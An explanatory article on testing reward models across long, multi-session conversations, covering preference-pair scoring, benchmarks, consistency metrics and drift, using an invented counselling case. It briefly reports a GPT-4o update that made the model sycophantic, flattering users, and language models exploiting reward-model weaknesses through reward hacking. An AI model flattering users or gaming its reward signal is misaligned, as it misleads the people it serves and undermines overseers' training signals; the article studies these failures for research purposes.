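# Evaluating Reward Models on Long Multi-Session Dialogues

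## Reward models and how they are tested

A reward model scores or compares candidate replies from a language model, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but people can say which of two replies they prefer, and a reward model can learn to predict those choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to write replies that score higher. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several drafts to show a user.

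Much of this practice developed around single questions and answers, but many conversations are longer. A tutoring or counselling assistant may talk to the same person week after week, and a reply that reads well on its own can contradict something they settled a month earlier. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether reward models can detect such contradictions.

### A conversation in six sessions

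In an invented case, Ines, a hospital pharmacist, has stopped speaking in her team's Monday meetings. Once a week for six weeks, she talks to an assistant that plays a counsellor in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on the links between what people think and what they do. The themes follow those of the counselling cases that *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses to test reward models.

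| Session | Theme | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathering information, setting goals | Ines wants to speak once in every Monday meeting. She asks the assistant not to write her words for her, because scripts have made her more anxious in the past. The assistant agrees. She mentions that she spends her weekends caring for her father. |
| 2 | Challenging automatic thoughts | She names the thought that keeps her quiet: if she gets something wrong, everyone will see that she is not up to the job. They settle on a small task, asking one question on Monday. |
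| 3 | A shared account of the problem | She asked her question and nobody reacted badly. They work out the loop: fear leads to silence, and silence leaves the fear untested. |
| 4 | Deeper beliefs | She describes a dispensing error from her first year, and the rule she drew from it, that she must never make a mistake. |
| 5 | Preventing relapse | They make a plan for bad weeks: write down the feared outcome, say one sentence anyway, compare the two afterwards. |
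| 6 | Consolidation | Ines reports that she said nothing on Monday and does not know what to do about next week. |

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation, and a multi-session dialogue is a series of sessions with gaps between them. The *history* is everything before the reply being judged, including earlier sessions. If each session has twenty turns and Ines gives her bad news in the third turn of session six, the history is 102 complete turns plus the message she has just sent.

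Suppose there are two candidates for the assistant's next reply. Candidate A asks what she was afraid of on Monday, brings back the plan from session five, and asks which single sentence she might manage next week. Candidate B, which is warm and fluent, gives her three sentences to read out and suggests that she rehearse them on Saturday. Someone who sees only her last message may well pick B because it offers a solution to her problem. Someone who remembers session one, about a hundred turns earlier, will see that A is better, because B breaks the assistant's promise about scripts and sets homework for a day set aside for her father.

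### From preference pairs to scores

Candidates A and B, with the label that A is better, form a preference pair, which is two candidates for the same prompt, one labelled *chosen* and the other *rejected*. In a dialogue, the prompt is the history. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the other reply, so both replies in a pair may be wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one reply, but common practice is to keep only which one they preferred. They may also rank several replies at once, and a ranking of four replies yields six pairs.

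To turn pairs into scores, most developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. With s(A) and s(B) for the reward model's scores, the formula is:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give exactly one half. If the reward model gives candidate A a score of 2.0 and candidate B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability is 1 divided by 1.22, or about 0.82. This implies that a person would prefer A about 82% of the time.

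Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human label. Here that loss is about 0.20. If the model had scored the two replies the other way round, it would have given the correct label a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would have been about 1.70. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus that probability, or 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model gets badly wrong change it most.

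The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. The two candidates in a pair always share a prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how a score from session one compares with a score from session six. If someone plotted the raw scores of Ines's assistant and found that they fell week by week, the plot alone would be weak evidence that the replies were getting worse.

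### Scalar reward models and generative judges

This training produces a scalar reward model (called "discriminative" in some papers), which takes the history and one candidate reply and returns one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. To compare A with B, they run it once on each reply and see which score is higher.

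A generative judge is a language model prompted to choose the better reply, often with reasons. It receives instructions about what to value, the dialogue history, and usually both candidates, and returns text containing a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation. The prompt instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, explain its comparison, and then finish with a letter for the first assistant, the second, or a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the replies, two common sources of error. Researchers call it position bias when a judge favours a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. A scalar reward model avoids this because it scores each candidate separately.

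A general-purpose language model can serve as a judge without further training on preference pairs, and developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. They can also ask it to rate one reply at a time rather than compare replies, which makes it behave more like a scalar model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their judges both ways and reported whichever setting suited each model better.

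### Why an error in the reward model spreads

If the assistant sends Ines candidate B, one person gets a poor reply, but if the reward model scores B above A, many more people may get similar replies, because training uses the reward model's scores repeatedly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. A reward model that overrates ready-made scripts would push the language model toward them on every training prompt where a script was possible. The language model could then use scripts in conversations that no annotator had looked at.

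OpenAI wrote that account after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

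Several things changed at once in that update, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A later case has a clearer cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors, which grew across several model generations, to a reward signal meant to encourage a selectable "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared outputs on the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal tended to favour outputs with the creature words over those without. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples where the personality was switched off, and OpenAI found many examples in the data for a later model. A single mention was harmless, so someone reading replies one at a time would have had little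 reason to object.

Even a reward model without such an obvious quirk becomes unreliable when a language model is trained against it for long enough. Lambert recounts an experiment that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second, because the language model was by then learning what scored well on the first model specifically.

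### Benchmarks and pairwise accuracy

Training a language model to evaluate its reward model is expensive, so researchers also test reward models directly. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and candidate replies, with labels for which replies are better and a rule for scoring. The most common score is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model ranks the chosen candidate above the other. A scalar model does this by giving the chosen candidate the higher number, and a judge does it by naming that candidate. A reward model that gets 780 out of 1,000 pairs right has a pairwise accuracy of 78%, while guessing gives 50%.

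The measure ignores margins, so a pair of responses scored 2.0 and 0.5 counts the same as a pair scored 2.0 and 1.99. It also depends on the labels. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) reports that the older test sets had a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with each other.

RewardBench was the first general benchmark for reward models, and later benchmarks followed its design. Its core set has 2,985 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the labels can be checked, for example because the rejected code contains a bug. By 2025 it had become too easy for the best models. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, with more than 18,000 pairs across 49 kinds of request from real users. It also added Best-of-N tests, in which the reward model must rank one winner above every other candidate. Its labels are based on GPT-4's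 scores, and human annotators agreed with them on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs they sampled.

RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most items have one correct reply among four, so guessing earns 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier evaluations. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They also caution that high accuracy is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2, shuffling the four replies before each judge picks one.

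Different kinds of reward model came first on these benchmarks. A generative judge, GPT-4o, came first on RMB, while a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Newer models have since replaced most of those judges, so the exact order matters less than the fact that it changes with the benchmark.

The general benchmarks all use short contexts. Lambert and colleagues identify only one component of RewardBench as multi-turn, a set of older Anthropic pairs that they kept apart from the core and gave half weight. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of Ines with a role-play benchmark that covers role consistency and coherence across turns. The two conversations in each pair share the same context, a single interaction, and differ only in the final assistant message. Training data is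 much the same. *MUSIC* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on whole conversations, describes the widely used preference datasets as mostly single-turn pairs, or longer ones that differ only in the last turn. Reward models can learn little from such data about drift, a gradual and unwarranted departure from an earlier standard.

Longer tests began to appear in 2026. In January, *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to measure how well they judge the way a language model manages its memory of a long text. PRMB, from March 2026, is built specifically for multi-session dialogue. It draws on 118 counselling cases of six sessions each, uses running summaries instead of the full transcript, and contains 6,948 preference pairs and almost as many Best-of-N items.

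The order of the models changes again on PRMB. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, ranks fourteenth of the sixteen models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, another scalar model of the same size, ranks first, although it scored more than eleven points below the Skywork model on RewardBench 2. PRMB differs from the general benchmarks in both subject and length, so the reversal could come from the counselling, the long history, or both.

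## Coherence, consistency and drift in long conversations

Candidate B gives Ines three ready-made sentences, which answers her latest question but breaks an earlier promise. A test has to score how well a response answers the question separately from whether it keeps earlier promises. Researchers use "coherence", "consistency" and "drift" loosely, so these terms need exact definitions.

A reply is *coherent* if it follows sensibly from the conversation so far. It is *consistent* if it agrees with earlier facts, commitments, instructions and role, unless there is a reason to change. *Drift* is the gradual, unwarranted departure mentioned earlier, and each step of it may look acceptable. Unlike incoherence and inconsistency, which can occur in a single reply, drift only shows over a series of replies.

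Candidate B is coherent but inconsistent. A reply can also be consistent but incoherent. Suppose Ines reports that she said nothing on Monday, and the assistant replies that her goal is to speak once in every Monday meeting and that she cares for her father at weekends. Both statements are true and the assistant has broken no promise, but it has ignored what she just said.

Drift takes longer to appear. In session two the assistant suggests a topic for Ines's question. In session three it offers an opening phrase in case she gets stuck, in session four it rewords a sentence she drafted, and in session five it drafts a sentence for her to change. In session six it writes all three sentences itself, which it had agreed not to do. Each step slightly extends the one before, and no two neighbouring turns conflict.

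Suppose a rater scores how much of Ines's wording the assistant supplies, from 0 (none) to 10 (all of it), and the scores for the six sessions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. An alarm set to go off when the score rises by more than 2 between consecutive sessions would never go off. A limit on the size of each step still allows a large total change over a long conversation. Detecting drift therefore requires comparing session six with the promise in session one.

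Some researchers use "drift" for changes that the user wants. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built 15,727 six-turn conversations about emails, posts and similar texts, and labeled a turn as drift when the user asked for a different style or tone. Under the definition above, a requested change is warranted, so it isn't drift.

### What a reply can be consistent with

"Consistent" always means consistent with something. In Ines's case there are four main candidates.

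| Consistent with | What the history contains | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated fact | Ines cares for her father at weekends. | The assistant suggests she use her free Saturdays to prepare. |
| An instruction | She asked the assistant not to write her words for her. | The assistant gives her a script. |
| A role | The assistant plays a counsellor in the style of CBT. | The assistant takes her side like a friend and tells her that her colleagues are not worth the worry. |
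| A plan that spans sessions | They agreed on a routine for bad weeks. | The assistant starts a new exercise and never mentions the routine. |

Facts, instructions and roles differ in how easy they are to check. To check a fact, a rater needs to find one earlier sentence. An instruction stays in force until someone withdraws it, so a rater has to find it and make sure that nothing later cancelled it. A role covers manner as well as content, and raters can reasonably disagree about, for example, whether a counsellor would make a particular warm remark.

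Plans are harder still, because order matters. If the assistant had moved on to Ines's deeper beliefs in session two, before they had worked out a shared account of the problem, it would have departed from the plan without contradicting anything either of them had said. A reply can also break a plan by leaving something out, and a rater who searches only for contradictory sentences will miss the omission.

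### When a change is warranted

The definition of consistency allows a change when there is a reason for it, and several hard cases turn on that exception.

Users can change their minds. If Ines says in session four that she would like a written sentence after all, her new instruction replaces the old one, and the assistant stays consistent by writing the sentence rather than refusing because of session one. The case is less clear if she never asks but thanks the assistant every time it rewords something. She may have relaxed the rule by accepting the help, or she may trust her counsellor and not have noticed that the promise has lapsed. She wanted the rule because scripts had made her more anxious, and nothing suggests that this has changed, which favours calling the rewording drift. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask her.

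A counsellor may also rightly change strategy. After Ines stayed silent on Monday, the assistant might set aside the goal of speaking in every meeting and suggest that she first raise her point with one colleague. This departure from the plan is justified because she has just tried the plan and it didn't work. If Monday had gone well, the same suggestion would lack that justification. To label the change, a rater therefore needs to know both the old plan and what has happened since. It helps if the assistant explains the change, but the rater still has to check that the explanation is true.

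Corrections also look like contradictions. Suppose Ines said that her dispensing error happened in her first year at work, but in session five the assistant says it happened last year. In session six the assistant admits the mistake and gives the right date. This contradicts what it said in session five but agrees with what Ines said. Ines knows her own life better than the assistant does, so her account is the standard and the correction is consistent.

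If the assistant repeats "last year" instead, its answer matches its most recent statement but is still wrong. Language models have trouble with their own earlier errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports an experiment on maths problems that a user reveals over several turns. Deleting the model's earlier replies from the context partly restored performance, and in the recovered cases those replies had often distracted or confused the model.

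A reply is inconsistent if it conflicts with a standard that still holds at the time of the reply, and a conversation drifts if it gradually moves away from a standard that nobody has changed.

### Measuring consistency

Researchers often use a generative judge for this. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) defines three metrics that rely on such a judge. It studies language models given written personas to play people such as a patient, a student or a casual chat partner. These models often slip out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns of advice.

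The judge compares a reference x with a line y and returns J(x, y), which is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not. For *prompt-to-line consistency*, the judge compares each of the T lines r₁ to r_T with the persona prompt P, and the score is the average:

C(prompt-to-line) = (1 / T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over t = 1 to T

For *line-to-line consistency*, the judge compares each line with every line before it, and the line keeps its lowest result:

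C(line-to-line) = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the minimum over all i < t and the sum over t = 2 to T

A line scores 0 if it contradicts any earlier line. Suppose a simulated patient speaks five lines and the fourth contradicts the second. If the fifth is about something else, the overall score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the fifth corrects the mistake, it contradicts the fourth, and the overall score falls to 0.5. The score is also 0.5 if the fifth repeats the mistake, because it then contradicts the second. Applied to an assistant, the metric would score a correction no higher than a repeated mistake.

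*Q&A consistency* relies on K questions about the persona, such as whether the patient is comfortable in crowds. Each question has a reference answer a_k, taken from the persona prompt. After each turn t, a language model answers the same question from the dialogue so far, which gives â_(t,k), and the score is the share of answers that match:

C(Q&A) = (1 / (T × K)) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_(t,k)), summed over all turns and questions

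This can detect a change in what the character seems to believe even when no single line contradicts another.

All three scores are averages, so they don't reflect the order of events. If five of twenty lines break the persona, prompt-to-line consistency is 0.75 whether those lines come at the end or are scattered through the conversation. Only the first pattern looks like drift, and seeing it requires plotting the results turn by turn.

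Abdulhai and colleagues applied the metrics to three small open models in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. Gemma-2-2b, playing the patient, scored 0.984 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.665 on prompt-to-line consistency. It almost never contradicted itself, but about a third of its lines departed from the persona. Comparing the patient's lines only with each other would have missed most of these departures.

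To validate the judge, the researchers had thirty annotators rate excerpts on a six-point scale, then converted the ratings into consistent or inconsistent. The paper gives two sets of averages that don't match. In its tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time and people agreed with each other 73% of the time, while the text gives 77% and 69%. The judge's lead is larger on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), at 0.55 against 0.30 in the tables and 0.40 against 0.06 in the text. It is encouraging that the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other in both versions, but the results also mean that people often disagree about what counts as consistent.

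Agreement varied with the metric. It was about 90% or higher in all three settings for line-to-line consistency. For Q&A consistency, it was 78% with patients but only 50% in casual chat, which is chance level for a balanced set of yes-or-no questions.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used prompt-to-line consistency as a reward to train Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% in casual chat, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. An automatic judge supplied both the reward and the final score, but human ratings of ten dialogues also supported the improvement. The researchers caution that their metrics may penalise justified changes, such as a simulated patient getting better because the therapy is working. They leave dialogues that span several sessions to future work.

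### Changes of character in long sessions

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in extended ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). It later reported over 95% reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates meant to identify risk that emerges over time through subtle cues. To measure how much conversation length affects reliability, researchers need to compare the same request with and without the long history, because an overall reliability figure doesn't isolate that effect.

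Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, made such a comparison with 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two tools in which a model works on code for hours. At chosen points they copied the model's context, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the question could not influence the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the manner of a standard assistant. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. For example, when asked for its favourite programming language, one model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session.

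On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap reached 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's stayed close to zero. The session was a Claude Code transcript, so for most of the models the test measured how they respond to another model's conversation.

Results from the full set of sessions are weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 with the main judge, but the five judges the researchers tried disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative. The ranking of the models was more stable than the size of the effect.

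The timing also makes it hard to call this drift in the strict sense. The gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions produced similar gaps. This looks like a quick response to being in the middle of real work, with little sign of a standard gradually weakening. A preference for Python also doesn't violate any user request. But some consequences were more practical. Claude models in the main panel also became worse at following an instruction to output only a single command.

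ContextEcho also tested whether compaction reverses the change in the model's manner. When a session grows too long, the coding tool replaces older material with a summary, which removes much of the text that caused the change. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance for "no meaningful change". If an unrelated session can produce the same gap, whatever working text remains after compaction may be enough to sustain it.

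Not all newer models are steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Ding and colleagues found the largest gap, 1.20, in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

Role-play provides better evidence of gradual change. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judges who had not seen the persona rated the latest stretch on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. With no intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few of the symptoms in the prompt.

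Reminding the model of its role slowed the later decline but did not stop it. Repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27%. The most effective method, which slowed it by 87%, used a second model to identify which behaviours had faded and write an instruction about them. Part of the decline could be natural, since a student has fewer occasions to describe symptoms once the conversation moves on from lessons and homework, but that would not explain why reminders made such a difference. The decline also depends on the role. Leins and colleagues left out personas with mild or no symptoms because these show negligible drift.

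Models can change gradually even without a persona. In Ko and Geiping (2026), *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, copies of the same model debated each other for 20 turns. Different models' replies began close together in a numerical representation of their meaning, then moved apart as each model approached its own typical end state. The same pattern appeared when both copies had a neutral role. These results show that replies shift over a conversation, but whether the shift is unwarranted depends on the conversation's purpose.

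### Tasks spread over several turns

Other experiments test whether a model can still do a task when the details arrive bit by bit. The best known is from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). It takes tasks that normally fit in one message and splits each into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one per turn.

In one example, a user asks how much profit a friend made on a house. Over the next messages, the user adds that the friend bought it for $80,000, spent $50,000 on repairs, and saw its value rise by 150%. The increase is $120,000, which makes the house worth $200,000. Subtracting the $130,000 in costs leaves a profit of $70,000. A model that answers before the last detail arrives has to guess the sale price, and it may keep parts of that guess after the user provides the real figure.

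The researchers tested each task as the original message, as a bulleted list of its pieces in one message, and with those pieces spread over several turns. They ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times for each version. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over turns lowered performance by 39% on average.

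Most of this loss came from unpredictability. Laban and colleagues define a model's *aptitude* on a task as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run. The causes Laban and colleagues identify include answering too early and relying too heavily on earlier wrong answers (the fourth hard case above).

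These results concern consistency with stated facts more than drift. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task over two turns was enough to cause the large drop, and splitting it over as many as eight did not make the drop proportionally larger. The tasks had answers that a program could check or score, and they fitted into a single session. Laban and colleagues did not test open-ended conversation, so the 39% figure can't be assumed to apply to counselling.

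Later studies reproduce the effect, but its size varies widely. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% on maths problems and recovers 75 to 100% of the gap by training the models on such conversations. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models that could search a collection of documents for facts. The average loss was 11.7%, and unreliability rose by 47%. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points, although its results also became less predictable. For four of the seven search methods, rewording the question accounted for the whole loss, and spreading it over several turns slightly reduced that loss. A drop in a multi-turn test may therefore come from rewording rather than from the number of turns.

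Stronger models handle some kinds of change well. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users added details, revised them, or switched to a related task. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of maths problems when it received them in one message and 97.0% when the user revised two details. It solved only 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice, and 80.5% when all three kinds of change occurred twice each. On 50 software problems, all six changes together lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by two percentage points, or one problem, and did not lower DeepSeek V3.2's.

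Longer dialogues on real problems give less reassuring results. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses threads of questions from real patients, and every model it tested did worse after the first question. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on a 100-point scale. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so length is not the only possible cause.

Programming offers a cleaner test of consistency, because automated checks can show whether code that used to work still does. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks whose requirements accumulated over eight turns. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct earlier broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it.

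## Why short preference pairs miss drift

Drift builds up over many turns, but most preference data compares two replies at a single point. The argument that such data misses drift has three premises:

1. Common preference datasets hold single-turn pairs, or longer pairs that differ only in the last turn.
2. A comparison carries information only about what differs between the two candidates.
3. Drift lies in the part that the candidates share, or in differences too small to notice one at a time.

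If all three premises are true, a reward model can do well in training and on benchmarks without learning to recognise drift. The third has an important exception, because a single reply can break an old promise outright, as candidate B does.

### What the datasets contain

*MUSIC* attributes much of the shortage of longer comparisons to cost. Annotators need far more time to compare two long conversations, which may differ subtly in several places, than to compare two answers to one question. The Skywork preference set, which developers have used for several leading reward models, is consistent with this shortage.

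Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar imbalance in openly published training recipes in *TURNWISE*. Their remedy makes conversations longer without changing where the candidate responses differ. They have GPT-4.1 write user messages related to an existing prompt, then add these before the prompt as earlier turns. The original prompt stays last so that its preference pair remains usable.

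Even when a dataset contains whole conversations, developers often train on only the last reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes this as the usual way to adapt Anthropic's dialogue data, with everything before the last reply treated as fixed context. In use, however, a language model has to continue from its own earlier replies. If it tends to adopt a user's wording bit by bit, a fixed dataset may contain no history in which that has happened.

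### What cancels when two replies share a history

The score from a scalar reward model has two parts:

s(history, reply) = a(history) + b(history, reply)

Here a(history) is the average score that the model gives to replies at that point in the conversation, and b(history, reply) is how far one particular reply lies above or below that average. For two replies to the same history h, the difference is:

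s(h, A) − s(h, B) = [a(h) + b(h, A)] − [a(h) + b(h, B)] = b(h, A) − b(h, B)

The term a(h) cancels, so training on such pairs places no constraint on it.

Suppose the assistant has drifted by session six, and two reward models score candidates A and B. Both models have b = 1.0 for A and b = −0.5 for B. The first has a = 0 for every history, while the second gives low scores to conversations that have gone wrong and has a = −4 for this one. The first model's scores are therefore 1.0 and −0.5, and the second's are −3.0 and −4.5. The difference is 1.5 in each case, so both models predict that 82% of people would prefer A, and they have the same training loss. They also get the same result on a pairwise benchmark or a Best-of-N test. A third model that favoured drifted conversations, with a = +4, would do equally well.

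Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the training loss, the pairwise accuracy and every ranking within that prompt unchanged. A generative judge that names the better of two replies doesn't produce such a quantity, a(h), although a developer can ask it separately how the conversation has gone so far.

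The term a(h) can be useful even though training does not determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the model's average score for each prompt, which they estimated from separately generated replies. The subtraction changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points, so they had learned useful information that their training loss did not require.

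In the same way, a reward model might pick up some sense of whether a conversation has gone wrong. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this, and can even be higher for the worse model. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings. One version learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. The first had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. These experiments compare different prompts rather than earlier and later stages of one conversation, so they support the algebra but do not measure drift.

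Besides collecting absolute ratings, developers can constrain a(h) by comparing replies to different prompts, where a(h) no longer cancels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that developers have no inherent reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It found comparisons across prompts most useful when the replies to any one prompt were similar. For Ines, a rater might compare a conversation in which the assistant kept its promise with one in which it gradually stopped keeping it.

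The unconstrained term, a(history), matters more when a language model trains on whole simulated conversations, because the model's early replies become part of later histories. Its behaviour therefore changes a(history), which affects its reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a language model this way, using the average score of all the replies in a conversation as the reward. The language model still exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as in single-turn training, so longer training conversations do not by themselves repair a reward model.

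### Losses too small to notice

The third premise also covers differences that are visible but tiny. Suppose that in each turn, drift makes the reply 0.1 points worse than one that kept to the original standard. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person comparing the two replies prefers the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 52.5%. If the losses add up over 20 turns, the whole conversation is 2.0 points worse than one without drift, and a person comparing the two conversations would prefer the better one about 88% of the time.

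Distinguishing a preference rate of 52.5% from 50% takes about 1,500 comparisons, which give a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. If the rate were 88%, a dozen comparisons would usually be enough.

Preference datasets often contain far more than 1,500 pairs, so a reward model could in principle learn from small losses. But many of the pairs would need to contain the same kind of fault, and other differences between the replies would need to average out. Those differences may not average out, because a step of drift can also make a reply more appealing. When the assistant offers Ines an opening phrase, the extra help might make the reply seem 0.3 points better, while the step away from its promise makes it seem 0.1 points worse. With a net advantage of 0.2 points, people would choose the drifting reply about 55% of the time, and training would encourage the drift.

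The 88% figure also assumes that the rater notices what has gone wrong. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference between two candidates by an attention factor β. Leaving aside any default tendency to favour one candidate, the formula becomes:

P(better candidate preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the candidates are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choices near 50–50, and standard Bradley-Terry training treats both as small differences. If β, the rater's attention, is 0.1 because the rater has half forgotten session one, a loss of 2.0 has the same effect as a fully visible loss of 0.2, and the preference rate falls from 88% to 55%. The number of labels required is proportional to 1 / (β² × difference²), so halving β quadruples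 the number of labels. The value of 0.1 is invented, and Xing's main results are theoretical, but the model is still a good reason to doubt that longer comparisons will help unless raters can find the promise that the assistant broke.

### When a last-turn pair is enough

Candidates A and B look like a counterexample to this argument. They share a history of 102 complete turns and differ only in the final reply. The pair still tests something important, because B breaks the promise from session one.

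The term b(history, reply) depends on the history as well as the reply, so a reply can lose points for contradicting the history. A last-turn pair can therefore expose a contradiction, provided that the rejected reply conflicts with the history, the reward model receives the full history, and the person labelling the pair has read far enough back to notice the conflict.

Such a pair can begin after the assistant has drifted. Suppose the assistant drafted a sentence for Ines in session five. In one candidate for session six, it drafts three more. In the other, it admits that it has been writing too much for her and asks her to try first. A reward model needs access to the original standard to prefer the second candidate for the right reason. The pair can't show whether the reward model would rate this conversation below one that had never drifted, because both candidates share the drifted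 history.

Last-turn pairs can test consistency and whether a reward model favours a return to the original standard. Critics of short preference pairs often treat two separate faults as one. The pair may contain too little history, or the candidates may differ in too small a part of the conversation.

| | Candidates differ in one reply | Candidates differ over many turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Short history** | Two answers to Ines's latest message, with nothing before it. A rater can see neither the broken promise nor the drift. | Two five-turn conversations. A rater can see a fault that recurs within them, but not a promise from an earlier session. |
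| **Long history** | Candidates A and B after six sessions. A rater can see the broken promise, but cannot use the pair to rank the shared conversation. | Two complete six-session conversations. A rater can compare one that drifted with one that did not. |

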